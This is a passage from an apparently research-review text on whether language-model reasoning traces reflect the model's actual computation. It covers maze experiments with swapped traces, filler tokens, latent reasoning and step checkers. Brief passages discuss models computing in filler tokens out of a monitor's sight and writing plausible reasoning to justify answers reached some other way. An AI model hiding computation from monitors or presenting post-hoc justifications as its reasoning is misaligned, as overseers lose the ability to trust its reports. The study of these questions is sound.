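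A checking program replays the trace, keeps its own lists of open and closed cells, and flags the first illegal line. It also compares the model's route with the route the written search found. A route counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

The researchers used two kinds of training maze. The first, generated with Wilson's algorithm, has no loops, so only one direct route connects any two cells. The other, from the Searchformer paper, has walls in random places and can contain loops. For each kind, the researchers also made a swapped version of the training text by shuffling the traces among the problems, so that each maze kept its correct route but came with the A* search of some other maze.

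The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while a "drunkard's walk" produces open caves.

| Training mazes | Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Route only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
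| Wilson | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, because they searched a different maze from the one in the question. They still solved about as many mazes as the models trained on correct traces, and many more in the caves. A second training run with different initial weights and a second shuffle of the traces gave similar results.

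Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that a correct answer does little to show that the trace is valid, even for models trained on correct traces. Their evidence for this is weaker. When the Wilson model found a correct route in a loop-free maze, its trace was valid in 92% to 98% of cases. Over all five test sets, only about 4% of its correct routes followed an invalid trace, compared with about 14% for the model trained on random walls. In the second training run, more than 90% of correct routes probably had valid traces. The reported validity figures for that run are much lower, such as 42.6% on Wilson mazes, but each is just below the share of mazes solved, so they probably count valid traces out of all test mazes.

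The mismatches between search and route bear more directly on the third sense. The Wilson model wrote a legal search that reached the goal and then gave a different route in 8.2% of its answers, or about one in six of its legal searches. This could mean the model ignored its trace. It could also be the extraction failure that Kang and colleagues found in Sokoban, since these A* traces have no parent pointers and the model has to work out the route from coordinates and costs.

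For the fourth sense, the researchers trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those that needed up to 4,500. The share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. A model trained on Wilson mazes also solved only five of 100 very easy grids, which had the start and goal in open space, and it often wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

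Trace lengths also suggest that the Wilson model followed A* closely on Wilson mazes, the kind it was trained on, but hardly at all on mazes with random walls. The rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on Wilson mazes and 0.02 on mazes with random walls.

### What reinforcement learning did to the traces

The researchers then continued training with GRPO, a common form of outcome-based reinforcement learning, on 10,000 more mazes. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind as the training mazes.

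| Training mazes and text | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) | Valid traces among correct routes, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but trace validity barely changed for one model trained on correct traces and fell by almost half for the other. In that second model, the share of answers whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. Valmeekam and colleagues don't say why, but the model may have learned to skip some "create" lines, which would break A*'s rules but still leave useful information about the maze in the text.

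They also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. With a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces swapped, the models solved 60% to 65% of Wilson mazes, fewer than models trained on only correct or only swapped traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in the training text.

### The conclusion the researchers draw

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on these experiments in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* to argue that the text before an answer doesn't have to be meaningful, though they don't claim it never can be. The text may resemble reasoning because of the training data and not because of what the model computes. Users should therefore check the solution itself and not trust it because of the trace.

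The same group also found that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned to answer questions did better after training on incorrect traces with correct answers than after training on correct traces. In the group's study with human participants, seeing the reasoning made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers.

As an alternative, they suggest treating the intermediate text as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, there may be some added text PA such that

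P(the answer to T + PA is correct) > P(the answer to T alone is correct)

This inequality can hold even if PA makes no sense to a reader. They call the idea speculative, and it doesn't predict which additions will help.

Their argument explicitly excludes a language model's calls to external tools, because the tool has to be able to interpret them. The same reasoning applies to the set-ups in earlier sections where a program reads the model's moves or commands, as in the SAT solvers with an external store.

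### Objections and a reply

Training on swapped traces showed that a model can learn to solve mazes without valid traces. A model trained on valid traces may have learned a different method, so it could still depend on them. Overwriting lines in that model's traces would test this directly, but Valmeekam and colleagues don't report such a test.

A swapped trace is still a real A* search of the same kind of maze, with neighbouring cells, rising costs and a realistic length. A model that learns to predict such text may learn how grids work, and it gets thousands of extra forward passes before giving a route. Swapping removes the trace's connection to the particular maze but keeps its form and length, so the experiment can't show which of those two helped.

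The models were also small and trained only on mazes. The researchers got different results with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as sentences from a template. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training text | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
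| Route only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the untrained one. But the model trained only on routes also did far better, and it outscored the model trained on swapped traces on three of the four kinds of maze. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, and every correct route on depth-first and Wilson mazes came with a valid trace. So correct traces helped the pretrained model, while swapped traces brought almost no benefit. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen maze problems before, which would explain why it needed no traces on the easier mazes.

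The type of task may matter most. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeated the swap on grade-school math problems whose steps a program can check and whose difficulty is set by the number of operations. As the number of operations grew, accuracy with swapped traces dropped sharply compared with correct traces. The theory of written steps would predict this, because a swapped trace contains no intermediate results for the problem being solved, so the model has to carry out a long chain of dependent operations without writing any of them down.

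### Tests that corrupt the steps

Some studies corrupt the steps in a trace, but the results are easy to misread. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model reading a completed chain of reasoning may take its answer mainly from an explicit statement such as "the answer is 6". If a tester corrupts the middle of the Euclid trace but leaves "answer 6" at the end, and the model answers 6, the steps seem not to matter. If the tester changes only the last line to "answer 4" and the model answers 4, the text seems to matter a great deal. In both cases, the model could simply be copying the final statement. It may still have used the steps when it wrote them, so a fair test has to remove the stated answer and let the model continue from the altered step.

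*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found a pattern that fits this caution. Replacing the beginning or end of a reasoning trace made the right answer harder to predict, while replacing the middle made it easier. The result usually appears at the end of a trace, but that doesn't explain why replacing the beginning also made the answer harder to predict.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) separates the effects of wrong steps from those of wrong answers. Its training sets contain wrong steps with wrong answers, wrong steps with right answers, or right steps with wrong answers. The errors are of six types, appear in either the first or the last equation, and affect between 10% and 100% of the examples. With one clean version, this gives 361 configurations. The main finding, given in the title, is that later reinforcement learning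 repairs the reasoning. Corrupted fine-tuning data may therefore do less lasting damage than a test right after fine-tuning suggests.

### Dots in place of steps

If swapped traces help only by giving the model more forward passes, meaningless tokens should help too. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that they can. In its main task, 3SUM, the input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both positions, which leaves 0 once the carry is dropped.

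A written solution can list the sum of every pair and check whether a third string cancels it. The pairs don't depend on each other, so a model can process them in parallel. Each dot can stand for one pair, with one layer computing the sum in its activations and the next checking for the third string.

The researchers trained a model with 34 million parameters and four layers on 10 million examples. With 12 strings of three digits, the model got every test problem right when a row of dots came before the answer. Without the dots it got 66% right, which is close to guessing. With only six strings, it could do the task with or without the dots.

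They also checked that the network used the dots to compute its answers. They froze the trained network, retrained only its last layer and gave it fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them.

In the second task, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but the digits were disguised by a random shift that was given only at the end of the input. The filler in this task was a repetition of the input. The best of five runs reached 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

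To learn to use the dots, the models needed training examples with the pair sums written out. Half of their examples contained the full list of sums, and the other half had dots in its place. A model trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than with no extra tokens. The researchers also tried a more natural kind of written solution, which checks the second digit of three strings only if the first digits cancel, so each step depends on an earlier result. After training on these solutions, the model couldn't use dots in eight of nine runs.

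Even with polynomially many dots to read, a transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of shallow circuits from the theory of written steps. Dots can't carry a result from one step to the next, so they can't replace a trace for tasks like the cups problem, where each swap acts on the result of the last one.

The swapped maze traces may have worked like rows of dots, which would explain why they helped with mazes and failed on long calculations. But Pfau and colleagues' models needed training examples with the right steps, and the maze models trained entirely on swapped traces had none. Those models did see the correct route, written out move by move, which may have been enough supervision. Training a maze model on rows of dots as long as the traces would help settle this. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, swapped traces did better than filler tokens but worse than a real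 chain of thought on grade-school mathematics, so they seem to provide more than extra computation there.

### Solving problems without written steps

When Pfau and colleagues wrote their paper, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary tests. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that recent frontier models use irrelevant filler tokens to do more computation before they answer, although nobody had trained them specifically for this. The experiments use synthetic tasks, and the researchers don't claim that a model could use filler to hide misbehaviour from a monitor in realistic conditions. But a frontier model's answer may now depend on computation that its text doesn't show, which makes the third test more important for such models and harder to run.

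*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does extra computation without writing tokens, by passing its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly. The number of passes varied during training, so the researchers could read off a proper prediction after each one. They gave Huginn 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and recorded 30 passes for each.

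At first the model spread its probability over all the options. It then tended to favour a wrong answer that resembled the question, such as "fish" when asked what starfish are, and sometimes switched answers later. In 72% of the switches, it abandoned the wrong option most similar to the question, compared with the 25% that the researchers expected from chance. The model took 54% more passes to settle on an answer to the original questions than to versions in which the researchers had replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones.

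The researchers call this search and backtracking, but the comparison with a solver is loose. They count a switch when one option leads for at least three passes, then another leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. A gradual shift from one option to another would also count. The question supplies all the candidates, so the model never has to generate a move or return to an earlier position and continue from there. The result shows that a model can revise an answer without writing text, but not that it can run a depth-first search that way.

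### Checking prose by turning it into formal steps

A program can check an A* trace because the format is fixed. Ordinary prose must first be translated into a form a program can check, and two systems from 2026 use language models to do this.

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, turn a finished solution into a small program:

1. One model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the solution, so it can't adjust the facts to fit a mistake.
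2. Another translates each step of the solution into a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion, and names the earlier steps it uses.
3. A program checks that no step refers to a later one, recomputes the calculations and tests the constraints that it can evaluate.
4. A language model judges the remaining steps, such as deductions in ordinary language.
5. If a check fails, the original model gets a report of the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

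With this procedure, the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking improved from 25 to 27 of 30 problems (83.3% to 90.0%) on a mathematics competition and from 60.3% to 89.3% on robot planning tasks. A program checked 81% of the calculation steps in the competition solutions but only 3% in stories about family relationships, where the language model had to judge nearly everything.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still writing. The model has to write out the facts it uses, any background assumptions and a new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into logical formulas, and the solver Z3 tests the conclusion by refutation, as resolution provers do. If the step scores too low, the model goes back and rewrites it.

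Their results also show that the first two senses can differ widely. Averaged over eight tests, GPT-4o-mini answered 70.7% of questions correctly without the checker, but 21.5% were both correct and fully verified. With checking and rewriting, the figures rose to 78.5% and 46.6%. An unverified step may still be correct, because the translation can fail or the solver may be unable to decide. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions answered correctly with faulty reasoning.

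Both methods can miss errors in several ways:

- **Bad translations.** The checker tests the translated step, not the original sentence. In LogicTrack, the same model translates the step and judges whether it is faithful to the premises, so it may repeat its own misunderstanding. Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate their translations, and the average was 7.7 out of 10 when the verdict was right and 7.6 when it was wrong, so the rating hardly helps to find bad verdicts.
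- **Extra assumptions.** A step can pass because its background assumption already contains the doubtful inference. A solver will then confirm that the conclusion follows, and only the language model's judgement stands in the way.
- **Faulty solutions that pass.** On a separate set of grade-school solutions, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of those with errors and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.
- **Forced progress.** If two attempts at a step fail, LogicTrack keeps the better one and moves on, so a finished answer can contain steps that never passed.
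- **Missing steps.** On one science test, Qwen2.5-7B gave answers without any reasoning. It got 87.7% right, and none of its answers could be checked.

Even a perfect checker would cover only the second sense. It can confirm that the written reasoning is sound, but a model could write sound reasoning to justify an answer it reached another way. Rewriting adds to this problem, because the model may change the text until it passes without changing how it reaches the answer.

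Hu and colleagues also tried to teach models to check themselves. They fine-tuned three small models on about 6,000 solutions, many of which contained a faulty step, a backtracking marker and a verified correction. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 68.1% of questions correctly, compared with 56.8% when the original model worked with the external checker. But a smaller share of the fine-tuned model's steps passed the solver, so its score for correct answers weighted by the share of verified steps was lower, at 39.2% compared with 47.2%.
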